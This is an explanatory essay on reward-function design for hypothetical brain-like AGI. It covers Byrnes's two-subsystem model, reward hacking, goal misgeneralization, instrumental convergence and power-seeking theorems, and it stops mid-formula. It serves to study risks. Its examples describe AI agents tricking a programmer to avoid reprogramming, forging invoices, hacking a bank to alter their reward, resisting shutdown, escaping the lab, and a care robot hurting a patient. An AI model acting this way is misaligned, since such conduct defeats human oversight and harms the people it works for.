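# Default reward functions for brain-like AGI built without knowledge of social drives

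## A brain-like learner and the reward signal it needs

Brain-like AGI is hypothetical artificial general intelligence (AI that can invent technologies, run long projects and do the other mental work people do) that would learn and plan by methods similar to the human brain's. Nobody has built it. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has worked out the idea in most detail. In *Two subsystems* (2022, revised 2026), a chapter of an online series, he guesses that a superintelligent version is 5 to 25 years away, but allows that it might take more or less time. Brain-like AGI would differ in design from today's strongest AI systems, which are language models that start by learning to predict human text. A sympathetic researcher writing in the magazine Asterisk concedes that Byrnes's picture of the brain will have little to offer AI safety if language models reach general intelligence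 by their own route.

In this scenario, researchers learn how the human cortex learns, well enough to copy it, before anyone knows how the brain produces sympathy, guilt or the wish for approval. Byrnes thinks this order of events is likely because he thinks a machine can be intelligent without any of those drives. His evidence comes from human psychology, some of it from personal acquaintance. High-functioning sociopaths understand language, science and other people, and carry out elaborate plans, though their social instincts differ greatly from the usual ones. But by Byrnes's own account, sociopaths keep some social instincts (manipulating people interests them more than manipulating toys), so their example shows that intelligence doesn't require the normal set but leaves open whether it requires some.

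### Two subsystems and an empty slot

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which learns from scratch, and a steering subsystem, which the genes mostly hardwire. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain by volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its connections start at random settings, and its output is useless until it has learned from experience within one lifetime. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, runs reflexes directly. For example, a circuit in the mouse brainstem detects an expanding dark shape overhead, such as a diving bird, and makes the mouse run. The steering subsystem also sends the learning subsystem its training signals, above all reward. On this view, squirrels and people have roughly similar learning machinery, and squirrels bury nuts while people chase status largely because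 their brainstems reward different things.

As biological support, the Asterisk essay cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where one would expect evolution to put species-specific instructions. This fits the division but doesn't prove that the cortex starts blank. In his 2026 announcement of a new version of *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes acknowledges that evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker hold that the cortex contains innate modules. If they are right, engineers who copied the cortex faithfully might also copy some human tendencies, and the scenario would be less clear-cut.

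A learner without a steering subsystem has no goals. Jeff Hawkins, who also wants to reverse-engineer the cortex, finds this reassuring. Byrnes paraphrases him as saying that a cortex alone is like a map lying on a table, and replies that nobody plans to build a cortex alone. He gives the example of MuZero, a program that learned to play board games and video games from reward. Byrnes says that if its reward were fixed at zero, it would produce random outputs forever.

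So the programmers of a brain-like AGI will have to give it some reward function, the code that scores what happens and so drives the learning. This code may be very short. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes imagines AlphaZero, another game-playing program, with its rewards swapped to +1 for losing and −1 for winning. The same learning method would then produce an expert at losing, which is in effect a different game.

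Several kinds of filling already exist:

- A task reward scores a measurable outcome, such as a win, a profit or a passed test.
- A curiosity bonus scores novelty, surprise or improvement in the agent's own predictions.
- Empowerment measures, in bits, how much the agent's actions can influence what it later observes.
- A human-feedback signal depends on people's ratings, button presses or measured satisfaction, or on a model trained to predict them.

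### One learning step

Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to be a not-yet-invented variation on actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score called the reward. A model-based agent also learns to predict the effects of its actions. The actor proposes actions or plans. The critic is the value function, written V, which is the agent's learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a given situation.

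Suppose the agent moves from situation s to situation s′ and receives reward r. It computes a prediction error,

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. It then moves V(s) a fraction α of the way toward the better estimate: V(s) becomes V(s) + αδ. The same error strengthens or weakens the actor's tendency to do what it just did.

The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories* gives the example of a child learning that the sound of an ice cream truck means ice cream, which shows how value spreads from a reward to the events before it. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, the learning rate α is 0.5, and every value starts at zero. On the first day the child hears the truck, walks to its window and gets an ice cream worth 1. Hearing the truck and walking over produce no error. The ice cream produces an error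 of 1, so the value of standing at the window rises to 0.5. On the second day the walk still brings no reward, but it now produces an error of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so the value of the sound rises to 0.225. After many days the window's value settles at 1 and the sound's at 0.9, and the errors fall to zero because the child now expects the ice cream.

To plan, the agent imagines several courses of action, uses its model to predict where each one leads, and carries out the one that V rates highest. The reward function plays no part in this choice, because the events it would score have not happened yet. Suppose the child thinks of driving off with the truck. No past reward or punishment bears directly on that plan, so V's rating depends on the plan's resemblance to trucks, ice cream and other things the child has met. An agent clever enough to have original ideas will therefore rely on V to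 rate the plans on which V has had least training. If the child tries the plan, the real reward corrects V for next time. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes notes that this correction comes too late for some plans, such as an AI copying itself out of the laboratory or editing its own reward function.

The evidence that brains work this way comes from dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, though some neuroscientists deny the claim. In the 1990s, Schultz, Dayan and Montague found that 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons they recorded in macaques behaved almost exactly like δ (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026, *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*). The neurons fired more at an unexpected reward, less when an expected one failed to come, and no differently when a fully expected one arrived. Many laboratories have since repeated the result, but they have also found patterns that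 δ does not predict, such as dopamine climbing steadily as an animal nears a reward it fully expects, when the error should be zero.

In The Transmitter's essay, a neuroscientist complains that colleagues amend the standard model differently for each anomaly, so that no experiment could refute the whole family of models. The neuroscientist's laboratory has a rival theory, in which an animal looks back for the cause after something meaningful happens, as a diner who falls ill blames the new restaurant. However, Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, reported work on mice that strengthens the standard model.

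In reply to a reader, Byrnes called the reinforcement-learning description of the brain "definitely controversial", and suspected that much of the disagreement is about how broadly to define reinforcement learning. The scenario probably holds however the dispute over dopamine is resolved. If the look-back theory is right, the formula above is wrong about brains, but something must still mark which events are meaningful, and in a machine a programmer has to write that part.

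### How good rewards go wrong

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is scoring well on the reward as written while defeating its purpose. For example, a program trained to play Tetris learned to survive forever by pausing the game. Byrnes retells this case in *The technical alignment problem* (2022, revised 2026). It is one of dozens on record, so the evidence for specification gaming is experimental.

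Goal misgeneralization occurs when learned goals that matched the reward during training diverge from it in a new situation. Byrnes's clearest example is that many people refuse an addictive drug they have never tried. Their reward circuitry would score the drug highly, but their value function scores it low, and the value function determines what they do. Some people go further and in effect change the reward to suit their value function, as when an alcoholic takes disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. This is wise from the person's point of view, but if an AI did the same, its programmer would find it very hard to predict what it would end up trying to do. Removing every loophole from the reward function would not solve the problem, because many different value functions fit the same history of rewards and differ only in how they score situations that have not yet come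 up.

Instrumental convergence is the tendency of many different goals to favor the same means, such as gaining money and influence and avoiding being switched off. Byrnes imagines an AGI that wants to cure cancer and sees its programmer opening her laptop. It considers letting her reprogram it, predicts that this would make a cure less likely, and drops the idea because V rates it low. It then considers tricking her into leaving it alone, which V rates higher. The AGI needs preferences about the state of the world weeks or months ahead, because otherwise it would gain nothing by staying switched on and gathering resources, but it doesn't need an urge to survive for its own sake. Byrnes argues that such long-range planning makes an agent ruthless unless other motives restrain it, and he thinks people are evidence that other motives can.

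This last idea rests on theory. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, reached similar concerns by studying ordinary neural networks, including deception in pursuit of reward and goals that extend beyond the training that produced them. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that errors in the specified or learned objective can lead, through instrumental convergence, to loss of control. Their agreement gives the idea some support, but that support is still theoretical.

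### Ruthless, power-seeking, indifferent

Byrnes calls the agents he wants to avoid "ruthless power-seeking consequentialists" and elsewhere warns of "callous indifference". These phrases describe three different faults, and an agent can have one without the others.

An indifferent agent gives people's welfare no intrinsic weight, whether or not it does any harm. AlphaZero, for example, is completely indifferent when it plays a board game, but it is harmless. A power-seeking agent acts to gain resources and control, or to avoid being stopped. One of Byrnes's examples of self-preservation, an old, sick novelist who refuses to die until the book is done, fits this definition. The novelist resists being stopped for the sake of a further goal, but may still be honest and devoted to the grandchildren.

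A ruthless agent will use any effective means, including deception and harm. Such an agent can still care about others. Someone distressed by a friend's unhappiness might slip an antidepressant into the friend's drink against the friend's wishes, and a person who would do that sort of thing without limit would be ruthless out of concern. A ruthless agent also need not want power. A card cheat who cares only about winning the current hand is ruthless in this sense.

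The faults tend to occur together in a capable planner. If people's welfare has no weight in V, harming people doesn't lower a plan's score, and the agent will choose a harmful plan whenever it scores best.

### The drives nobody can yet write down

In most people, social drives count against such plans. These drives are innate rewards that depend on other people, and Byrnes traces sympathy, guilt, loyalty and the sense of fairness back to them. His proposal, which he calls a sketch, centers on two kinds of reward. Sympathy Reward, the subject of *Social drives 1* (2025), is pleasure when a friend or an admired person seems to feel pleasure, and displeasure when they seem to suffer. Approval Reward is pleasure when such people seem to think well of oneself, and displeasure when they seem to think badly. Imagining their reaction is enough to trigger it, so a person dressing alone can take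 pride in clothes that friends would like.

Byrnes suggests that a single circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem produces both sympathy and Approval Reward. When someone sees another person as an enemy, the same circuit makes the enemy's suffering pleasant. Sympathy makes a friend's suffering unpleasant, but looking away stops the displeasure just as helping does. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward helps keep people from looking away every time, because it is pleasant to imagine being seen as kind.

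This is a hypothesis, and Byrnes says it needs much more experimental data. The steering subsystem has no concept of a friend or of admiration. Those concepts form in the learning subsystem, in places the genome cannot specify in advance. Byrnes proposes that learned circuits, which he calls Thought Assessors, each learn to predict one of the steering subsystem's signals from whatever the person is thinking. Their predictions give the hardwired circuits rough information about the thought. The Asterisk essay offers songbirds as a parallel. A young bird's dopamine neurons respond to how closely a sung note matches its memory of an older bird's song, so at least one kind of brain computes reward from something learned and internal. It is unknown whether human sympathy works the same way.

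Byrnes calls a reward function behaviorist if it depends only on visible behavior and the state of the world, and not on what the agent is thinking. A behaviorist penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught lying, because the code can respond only to detected lies. Almost every reward function in the reinforcement-learning literature is behaviorist, including those for winning at chess and balancing a pole. The curiosity bonus is one of the few exceptions.

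## What developers would be likely to install

Byrnes has a forecast of how programmers will fill the empty slot, and it starts from a classification of everything a steering subsystem could contain. In *Two subsystems* he sorts the possible ingredients into three categories:

- Category A is whatever a steering subsystem must supply for general intelligence to develop at all. His main candidate is a curiosity drive.
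- Category B is the rest of the ordinary human set. It includes sympathy, guilt, loyalty and the other social drives, but also hunger, disgust, awe and the fear of spiders.
- Category C is anything else a programmer can invent, however unlike an animal's drives. Byrnes's examples include reward for inventing a better solar cell and reward for a rise in a company's bank balance.

He expects builders to start with A and C. AI researchers get publications, jobs and grants by making systems that perform well, so he thinks they will copy the learning subsystem, add the few drives it can't learn without, and reward the system for doing whatever they want done. Such rewards are easy to write and work well while the machine is still weak. Adding the social drives in B wouldn't help researchers' careers nearly as much, so he expects builders to turn to them only once an AGI is running. Some steps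 of this argument have much more evidence than others.

### The essentials

Byrnes thinks an AGI needs an innate curiosity drive mainly at the start, when it knows nothing. Without a push toward the unfamiliar, it might never learn enough to have projects. Once it is working on something like a solar cell, it will look for new information because it has learned that information helps, so its programmers could probably switch the drive off. Curiosity also needs to be directed toward useful subjects. Byrnes imagines a curious machine that ignores the physical world and spends eternity simulating Rule 110, a very simple computer rule that generates endlessly complicated patterns. He therefore suspects that developers will also have to reward attention to people, language and technology, much as the human brainstem seems to turn newborns toward faces and speech.

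If he is right about that, the border between A and B is blurred, because being drawn to faces and voices is one of the ordinary human social drives. The first brain-like AGI would then have something social in its reward function, though paying attention to people doesn't mean caring about them.

A drive to notice speech needs only a classifier that distinguishes speech from other sounds, which Byrnes calls trivial with today's tools. He thinks a competent researcher might find a working set of essentials after a couple of tries, but says it might be very hard. Nobody can check, because nobody has a copied learning subsystem to test the candidates on.

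Byrnes argues that a machine could be intelligent without social drives. He cites sociopaths, people with autism, people with schizophrenia, and a patient known as SM, who has no amygdala and more or less lacks negative social emotions. All of them have general intelligence, though their social drives differ greatly. Byrnes concludes that no aspect of the social drives is likely to be essential to general intelligence, and he doubts that they even help.

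Like the sociopaths, each of these groups keeps some of the drives that another lacks, and all of these people grew up among parents and teachers, most of whom had the usual drives. The cases make it likely that builders could leave out sympathy or guilt, but they are weaker evidence that a machine with no social drives at all would learn as a child does.

### Rewarding the bank balance

To show how naturally a developer would make up a reward function, Byrnes imagines kidnapping a random researcher from a machine-learning conference and demanding an AI that increases a bank balance. He bets that the researcher's code would include a reward function involving the balance. He thinks the AI would work for a while, then fail catastrophically once it was competent enough to borrow money or hack into the bank's website. Instrumental convergence could also give an agent with this reward a reason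 to escape its programmers' control.

One objection is that the programmer would notice the borrowing early and subtract debts from the reward. Designers do make such repairs. In *The Reward Problem*, Mathewson (2024) recounts how Sony's researchers trained an agent to beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo. They rewarded progress around the track and penalized leaving it or hitting a wall. The agent learned to follow a fast opponent, collecting reward without risking a collision, so the researchers added a reward for overtaking. They also wanted it to respect racing's loosely specified rules of sportsmanship. So some designers try to write a social norm into a reward, at least when breaking the norm would spoil the win.

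Designers can repair only the failures they have seen. These repairs don't protect against a strategy that only a more capable agent could find, and Byrnes expects the catastrophe to come from such a strategy.

### How people choose rewards now

Evidence about current practice comes from work on much simpler agents. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) collected reward functions from self-driving car research published in leading venues. They devised eight sanity checks for common errors and applied them wherever a publication gave enough information. They found flaws almost everywhere and suspect that rewards for other tasks are no better. Every publication in their survey reported designing its reward by trial and error.

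Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 24 experts in reinforcement learning about their most recent reward function, and 92% had designed it by trial and error. To see what this method produces, they then gave 30 people with training in the field, mostly doctoral students, an hour each to train an agent in a toy world.

The world is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's job is to spend as many time steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty again. A reward function here is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, yet 53% of the participants submitted one that failed to encode the task. This means that for at least one placement of the food and water, maximizing the reward did not maximize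 the time spent not hungry. The submitted rewards were correct 83% of the time when food and water were in adjacent corners, and 47% of the time when they were in opposite corners.

Most participants (83%) graded how good each situation was and overlooked that the agent adds rewards up over time. One gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever. If the food is nine steps away, the agent can collect 0.3 at every step by staying put. Setting out for the food gives it only a 39% chance (0.9 to the ninth power) of arriving before thirst returns, and once it is both hungry and thirsty, it loses 1 at every step back to the water.

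The participants also tended to abandon good rewards. Of the 22 who tried several and submitted one that worked in the easiest layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better with at least one standard learning algorithm. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents did with them, then changed only the discount factor γ and ranked them again. The rankings at 0.99 and 0.8 were almost uncorrelated (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order). One reward did several times worse at 0.99, where the agent gives more weight to the distant future, than at 0.8.

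This is one toy world, and a laboratory building AGI would spend far longer than an hour on its reward function. But more time might not fix the problem that the result about γ points to. Builders would tune their reward on early, limited versions of the machine, and the experiment gives some reason to doubt that a reward chosen this way will suit a version that looks further ahead.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure to help practitioners choose among reward functions to satisfy another person's preferences, and tests it in the same hungry-and-thirsty world. The measure doesn't give the agent a drive to care about that person.

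### What automated search selects for

A developer might leave the choice of reward function entirely to a search program. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) introduced this idea along with the hungry-and-thirsty world. It separated the reward, which drives the agent's learning, from a fitness score, which measures how well the agent does by the designer's standard. The goal was to find the reward that led to the highest fitness. The paper is framed in terms of evolution, but a computer tested each of 3,240 candidate rewards rather than evolving them.

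Fitness in their experiment counted only the steps on which the agent was not hungry. The best reward function still penalized thirst, giving −0.05 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry. Agents did worse with no penalty for thirst, and when the penalty was too large they stayed near the water and seldom ate.

In a second world, food appeared only inside boxes, and in one version the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best of 54,000 candidate rewards made being hungry slightly less unpleasant when a box was half open. Agents with this reward practiced opening boxes while they were still empty, and were ready when the food came. The reward acted as a simple drive to explore and handle objects, which supports Byrnes's view that something like curiosity will get into a reward function because it improves performance.

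A search over reward functions finds a social drive only if having one raises the score. It wouldn't raise the score of an agent alone in a grid, because there are no other agents to be kind to. A search that scored the welfare of a whole group might produce something like sympathy, but developers would have to want to optimize for group welfare.

Language models have made the search far more powerful. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) looked for the reward function that would produce the highest-scoring agent on a task. They gave the language model GPT-4 a description of the task and the code of a simulated environment, and it wrote 16 candidate reward functions. Their program trained an agent on each, kept the candidate whose agent scored highest, and sent GPT-4 a summary of how each component of that reward had changed during training. GPT-4 then wrote 16 revisions. With five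 rounds and five fresh starts, the program could try 400 candidates per task. The resulting rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 robot tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52% across all the tasks, and helped a simulated hand learn to spin a pen.

Later systems keep the same criterion. A prompt in *RF-Agent* (2026) tells the language model that its next reward function "should have a higher task score than any of" the earlier ones. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, puts 14 such methods into one framework and examines what some of the high-scoring agents did.

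Of 67 policies that had learned to make a simulated humanoid walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward. Two of the researchers watched the recordings and judged all nine unnatural, with a lot of frantic flailing. A simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The score gave too little weight to the patient's comfort, and the robot did badly on the same benchmark's separate measure of human preferences.

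This is indifference in an agent too simple to seek power. Two raters are very few, but the recordings of the robots are hard to dispute. The recordings suggest that automated search would tend to produce what Byrnes predicts, and would do so faster than people.

Search can also target things other than task success. Ma and colleagues let people comment on an agent's behavior in ordinary words, and GPT-4 revised the reward accordingly. In principle, builders could search for kindness in the same way if they could score it. The 2026 study suggests that kindness would be harder to score than success, because its two raters agreed closely about whether a robot had done its task (a correlation of 0.83) but much less about whether it had done it in a natural way (0.54).

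### What the builders say about motivation

Some groups are already trying to build AI modeled on the brain, or AI that learns mainly from its own experience. According to Byrnes in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, most researchers in these fields give little thought to what the reward should be. He says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will typically spend a few paragraphs on it. He names Jeff Hawkins, Yann LeCun and the pair David Silver and Rich Sutton as exceptions, but calls their proposals cursory and flawed.

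Hawkins has argued that intelligent machines will have no dangerous motivations. His book *A Thousand Brains*, which has a chapter on the existential risks of machine intelligence, divides the brain into the neocortex, which learns a model of the world, and an "old brain", the source of fear, hunger and sexual desire. The neocortex, he writes, "by itself has no goals or values". According to *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, a blogger's account of his conversation with the podcaster Sam Harris, Hawkins grants that there is some risk but denies that it is existential. He argues that the machines would have only the brain that people give them, and that people would give them only the neocortex.

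Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build a cortex alone, and he also finds a contradiction in Hawkins's book. Hawkins describes people as an intelligent model in the neocortex, able to imagine a better future that the old brain could ruin. But if the neocortex has no goals, it can't prefer a better future. Byrnes thinks every motive comes from the steering subsystem, including noble ones such as the wish to unravel the secrets of the universe, so a builder who wants a machine with a scientist's ambitions has to write a reward that produces them.

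Hawkins's position is stronger if builders stop at a model that people consult like a map. Byrnes expects them to go further. He compares what they want to hiring unlimited copies of Jeff Bezos for a dollar an hour, each able to found and run a company. Such AI would be worth enormous sums.

Hawkins's own project has already added a simple aim to the map. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 281*, the host introduces the Thousand Brains Project as a nonprofit that Hawkins created to turn his theory of the neocortex into sensorimotor AI, meaning AI that learns by sensing and moving. Its white paper, *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024), describes a platform for AI and robotics based on the principles of the human brain and presents it as an alternative to deep learning. The project's first system, Monty, identifies objects by moving its sensors over them. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025)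 attributes Monty's speed partly to "intelligent motor policies". Such a system has to treat some movements as better than others, and Monty does so by how well they help to identify an object, which is a harmless aim.

On the Thousand Brains Project's forum, markellingsen, who is outside the project, asked in *Is the Thousand Brains Project creating mechanisms akin to the prefrontal cortex?* whether machines without such mechanisms would be essentially amoral, since the prefrontal cortex plays a role in ethics. The reply began by noting that the columns of cells making up the neocortex are strikingly similar everywhere. If so, copying the prefrontal part too might add no special mechanism for morality, and on Byrnes's account decency would have to come from the rewards.

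The best-funded effort in the evidence here is at the Astera Institute, a nonprofit founded by Jed McCaleb and Seemay Chou. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) committed more than $1 billion over ten years to "safe, efficient and aligned AGI". One of the problems the announcement lists for Dileep George's team is how agents "correctly attribute rewards to actions" when feedback is rare, which concerns learning from a reward that has already been defined. Astera's *Neuro-AI* describes a similar program and measures progress on reinforcement-learning tasks where people still do much better than AI, which is a task reward and so belongs in Category C.

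In *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint* (2026), a Forbes article, McCaleb lists motivation, planning and decision-making among the things that transformers (the design behind today's language models) still lack. He also argues that people will have a better chance of understanding an AI that works more like the brain. That may be true of how it learns and plans, but people might not recognize its motives, since a faithful copy of the cortex could be motivated to increase a bank balance. Byrnes has worked for Astera, so people there have probably already heard his warning.

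The same article reports that LeCun's company, AMI, raised $1 billion to develop "world models", internal representations that a machine can use to predict events. These correspond to the learning subsystem. LeCun proposes a hardwired module for motives, which he calls the intrinsic cost. Silver and Sutton have also published a reward plan. Byrnes has a low opinion of both plans. He is one critic, but his criticism at least shows that two of the field's leading figures expect to write their rewards without first learning how human sympathy works.

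### Why the forecast could be wrong

Developers might try to build in social drives before neuroscience explains them. Psychologists can already describe what compassionate people do, and a programmer could try to reward something similar. Byrnes is working on a version of this. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* considers giving an AGI his Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward without the opposite drives, which make people enjoy an enemy's suffering and pick fights. He warns against copying human drives too closely, because they evolved alongside human bodies, culture and speed. Copying only some of them could also do harm, and he thinks sympathy alone might produce an AGI that straps everyone to tables on heroin drips, since this would maximize their pleasure.

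A reader of Byrnes's 2025 essay pointed out that developers already train language models with rewards that depend on a written set of principles, which another language model interprets. The builders of a brain-like AGI could do the same, and so reward kindness without knowing how the hypothalamus does it. Such a judge might not hold up against a capable agent, but its availability weakens the claim that builders can't write social rewards at all. It also makes a pure mixture of A and C less likely. Customers will complain about a rude or dishonest product, so companies would probably add some signal for pleasing people to the reward early. That signal would reward the machine for seeming considerate, which a ruthless agent can also do.

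Builders might instead wait until they understand the social drives. The incentives that Byrnes describes are weaker at a philanthropic institute. George told Forbes that startups have to worry about the next demonstration and the next round of fundraising, while a nonprofit can concentrate on research. Astera (2025) also announced more than $600 million for a neuroscience program under Doris Tsao, who is best known for her work on how the brain recognizes faces and objects. If that program studied the hypothalamus in time, researchers could understand the social drives before anyone built brain-like AGI. But its stated subjects are conscious experience, cognition and intelligent behavior, and Tsao specializes in the learning side of Byrnes's division of the brain.

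Astera plans to publish its research, so a decision to hold back would bind only Astera, and other groups could use what it had already published. In his *Notes*, Byrnes assumes that many groups will be able to build a brain-like AGI within a year or two of the first, and quite possibly within months. He also assumes, optimistically, that the first builders will know their machine is ruthless and will ask for help. His forecast therefore allows for builders who want to add social drives, but he expects them to start looking for a way to do so when they have little time left. How long they will have is a guess.

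## Task rewards

A task reward is the easiest kind to write, because the task usually already has a measure of success. A game-playing program gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A trading program gets the day's change in a bank balance, and a program that designs solar cells gets the efficiency measured on a test rig. The programmer doesn't need a theory of human motives and can see that the machine is learning when its score rises.

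Task rewards also work well at first, because a weak agent has few ways to raise its score and most of them are ones its programmer intended. A novice trading program can raise its balance only by trading well. The reward would also count income from forged invoices, but the program can't forge them yet. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes calls motivations of this sort "the worst" because their early success tempts developers to use them.

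### From trading to fraud

A planner with Byrnes's bank-balance reward would turn to borrowing and hacking. To see why, suppose the reward each day is the change in the balance since the day before, and the discount factor γ is 0.999 per day. After months of trading, the agent's value function V has learned to rate a growing balance highly.

An agent rewarded for money can increase its discounted reward by borrowing, without any dishonesty. Suppose it can borrow $100 today and repay $105 in a year, with a reward of +100 when the money arrives and −105 when it leaves. If the discount factor γ is 0.999 per day, a reward 365 days away is multiplied by 0.999^365, or about 0.69, so the repayment reduces the agent's discounted reward by only about 73. The loan is worth about +27, and the agent should take every such loan it can get. If γ were 0.9999, the repayment would count for about 101 and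 the agent would turn the loan down. The value of γ therefore determines whether the agent runs up debts, though the programmer probably chose it for some other reason.

Subtracting debts from the reward would fix this, but the new reward still counts a dollar from a forged invoice the same as a dollar from a sale. A planner can notice that without ever having committed fraud. It imagines sending the invoice, its model predicts that the customer will pay, and V rates the predicted balance highly. The agent may also predict fines and lost customers, but these matter to it only as money, so it will cheat whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. Any penalty the programmer adds will also depend on the agent being caught. Hacking the bank's website goes further, because the agent can change the balance that the reward code reads without obtaining any money.

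By this point the programmers will want to switch the agent off. Suppose it earns $1,000 a day, and nothing once it is off. With a daily discount factor of γ = 0.999, staying on is worth 1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.999), or $1 million, in discounted reward. If V is accurate, the agent will prefer any plan that prevents the shutdown and costs less than that. An agent with γ = 0.9 would pay only up to $10,000. Either agent could do this without fearing death, but it would have to understand what the off switch does and be able to think of a way around it.

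### Imitation or search

This example is only a story about one reward, but Byrnes gave a general argument in February 2026 in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), a dialogue with an imaginary optimist. The optimist objects that ruthlessness is a strange and specific thing to expect, since neither people nor language models are usually ruthless. Byrnes agrees, but says he has a specific reason for expecting it.

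Byrnes starts from what such an AI is supposed to do, such as found companies and run them for years, or invent new fields of science. An AI that chose its actions at random would never manage this, so something must explain how it finds the very rare actions that succeed. He thinks only two explanations work in practice.

In imitation learning, developers train an AI to predict what a skilled person would do, and the AI then does it. Byrnes thinks language models get nearly all their abilities this way, and that they aren't ruthless by default because the people they imitate aren't. But he argues that brains can't learn like this. For a language model, predicting the next word and writing it are almost the same operation. A person predicts a friend's next words as sounds but has to send commands to the larynx to speak, and there is no simple way to turn predicted sounds into those commands.

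The other explanation is search, which Byrnes calls consequentialism. The AI has goals for the future and looks for actions that will achieve them. A brain-like AGI would do this in two ways at once, because reinforcement learning and planning both search for actions that maximize an objective by any available means.

This kind of search gives no weight to anything missing from its objective. Suppose the trading agent has two plans. One earns $1,000,000 and harms nobody, and the other earns $1,000,001 and ruins a thousand customers. If V doesn't depend on what happens to the customers, the agent will choose the second plan for the extra dollar, without malice. An objective that includes human happiness can also go wrong. In Byrnes's example, an AI thinks it is good for a human to be happy, and a strong search for the surest way to make the human happy may lead it to drug them by force.

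He doesn't object to all ruthless search, and is glad to have it play chess and design computer chips. He says people who built reinforcement-learning agents and planners before language models took over the field will confirm that such an algorithm, if it works, tends to be ruthless unless somebody makes a special effort to prevent it. Their experience comes from small agents in games and simulations, and extending it to an agent that runs a company requires several assumptions.

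The argument assumes a powerful search with few restrictions. A planner that could choose only from a list of approved actions would miss most of the harmful plans, but it would probably also miss the brilliant ones its builders wanted. The argument also assumes that the agent cares about the fairly distant future, as the arithmetic about the off switch shows.

The most important assumption is that V gives people's welfare no weight. Humans also search for ways to get what they want, but most aren't ruthless, which Byrnes attributes to social drives that evolution gave them. So even on his account, search makes an agent ruthless only if nothing in its objective opposes harm. A task reward contains nothing that opposes harm, but the agent chooses plans using V, which it learned from experience, and V could include other preferences as a result.

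Readers of the essay also doubted that imitation and search are separate. One pointed out that developers now train language models with more and more reinforcement learning, and suggested that this could produce a capable planner that keeps humanlike goals because it began by imitating people. The same reader asked whether an AI might learn by imitation whatever people do when they invent things. Byrnes replied that a language model can imitate someone who has spent a month learning category theory (an abstract branch of mathematics), but can't imitate the learning process well enough to apply it to a new subject. The suggestion about humanlike goals is a serious one for language models, but it helps much less with a brain-like AGI, whose connections start at random settings and which has no imitated character to keep.

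### The mathematics of power-seeking

Byrnes argues from one kind of algorithm, but there is also a set of theorems about the same danger, based on what most goals have in common. The original paper, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), describes the world as a finite set of states, with actions that move the agent between them. A reward function gives each state a number. For any choice between two actions, one can then compare how many reward functions make each action the best one.

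For example, suppose an agent has two actions. "Stop" leads to a single end state, where the agent stays forever. "Go on" leads to a junction, from which the agent can move to any of three other end states. Suppose also that the rewards on the four end states are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, so each is equally likely to be the highest. If γ is close enough to 1, the rewards along the way hardly matter, and the best action is the one that leads to the best end state. Three of the four end states lie beyond the junction, so "go on" is optimal with probability 3/4.

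If "stop" is an off switch, the three other states stand for things the agent could do if it kept running. With a thousand of these, avoiding the switch would be optimal with probability 1,000/1,001, even though none of the rewards refers to staying alive. The effect depends on foresight, since an agent with γ = 0 would compare only the next two states, "stop" and the junction. If the junction's reward came from the same distribution as the others, this agent would be equally likely to choose either action.

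The result doesn't depend on random draws. Take any four different numbers, such as 9, 5, 2 and 0. Of the 24 ways to assign them to the four end states, "go on" is best in the 18 that don't put the 9 on "stop". Turner and colleagues proved a general version for agents that maximize their average reward over the long run. Suppose the set of long-run outcomes one action can lead to contains a copy of everything the other action can lead to. Then, for any reward function, at least as many reassignments of its rewards favor the larger set as favor the smaller one. In the video game Pac-Man, their example, dying leads to one "game over" state and staying alive leaves thousands of outcomes open, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid the ghosts, even though most of them are nothing like the game's own score.

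They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average, over reward functions R, of [V\*(s) − R(s)].

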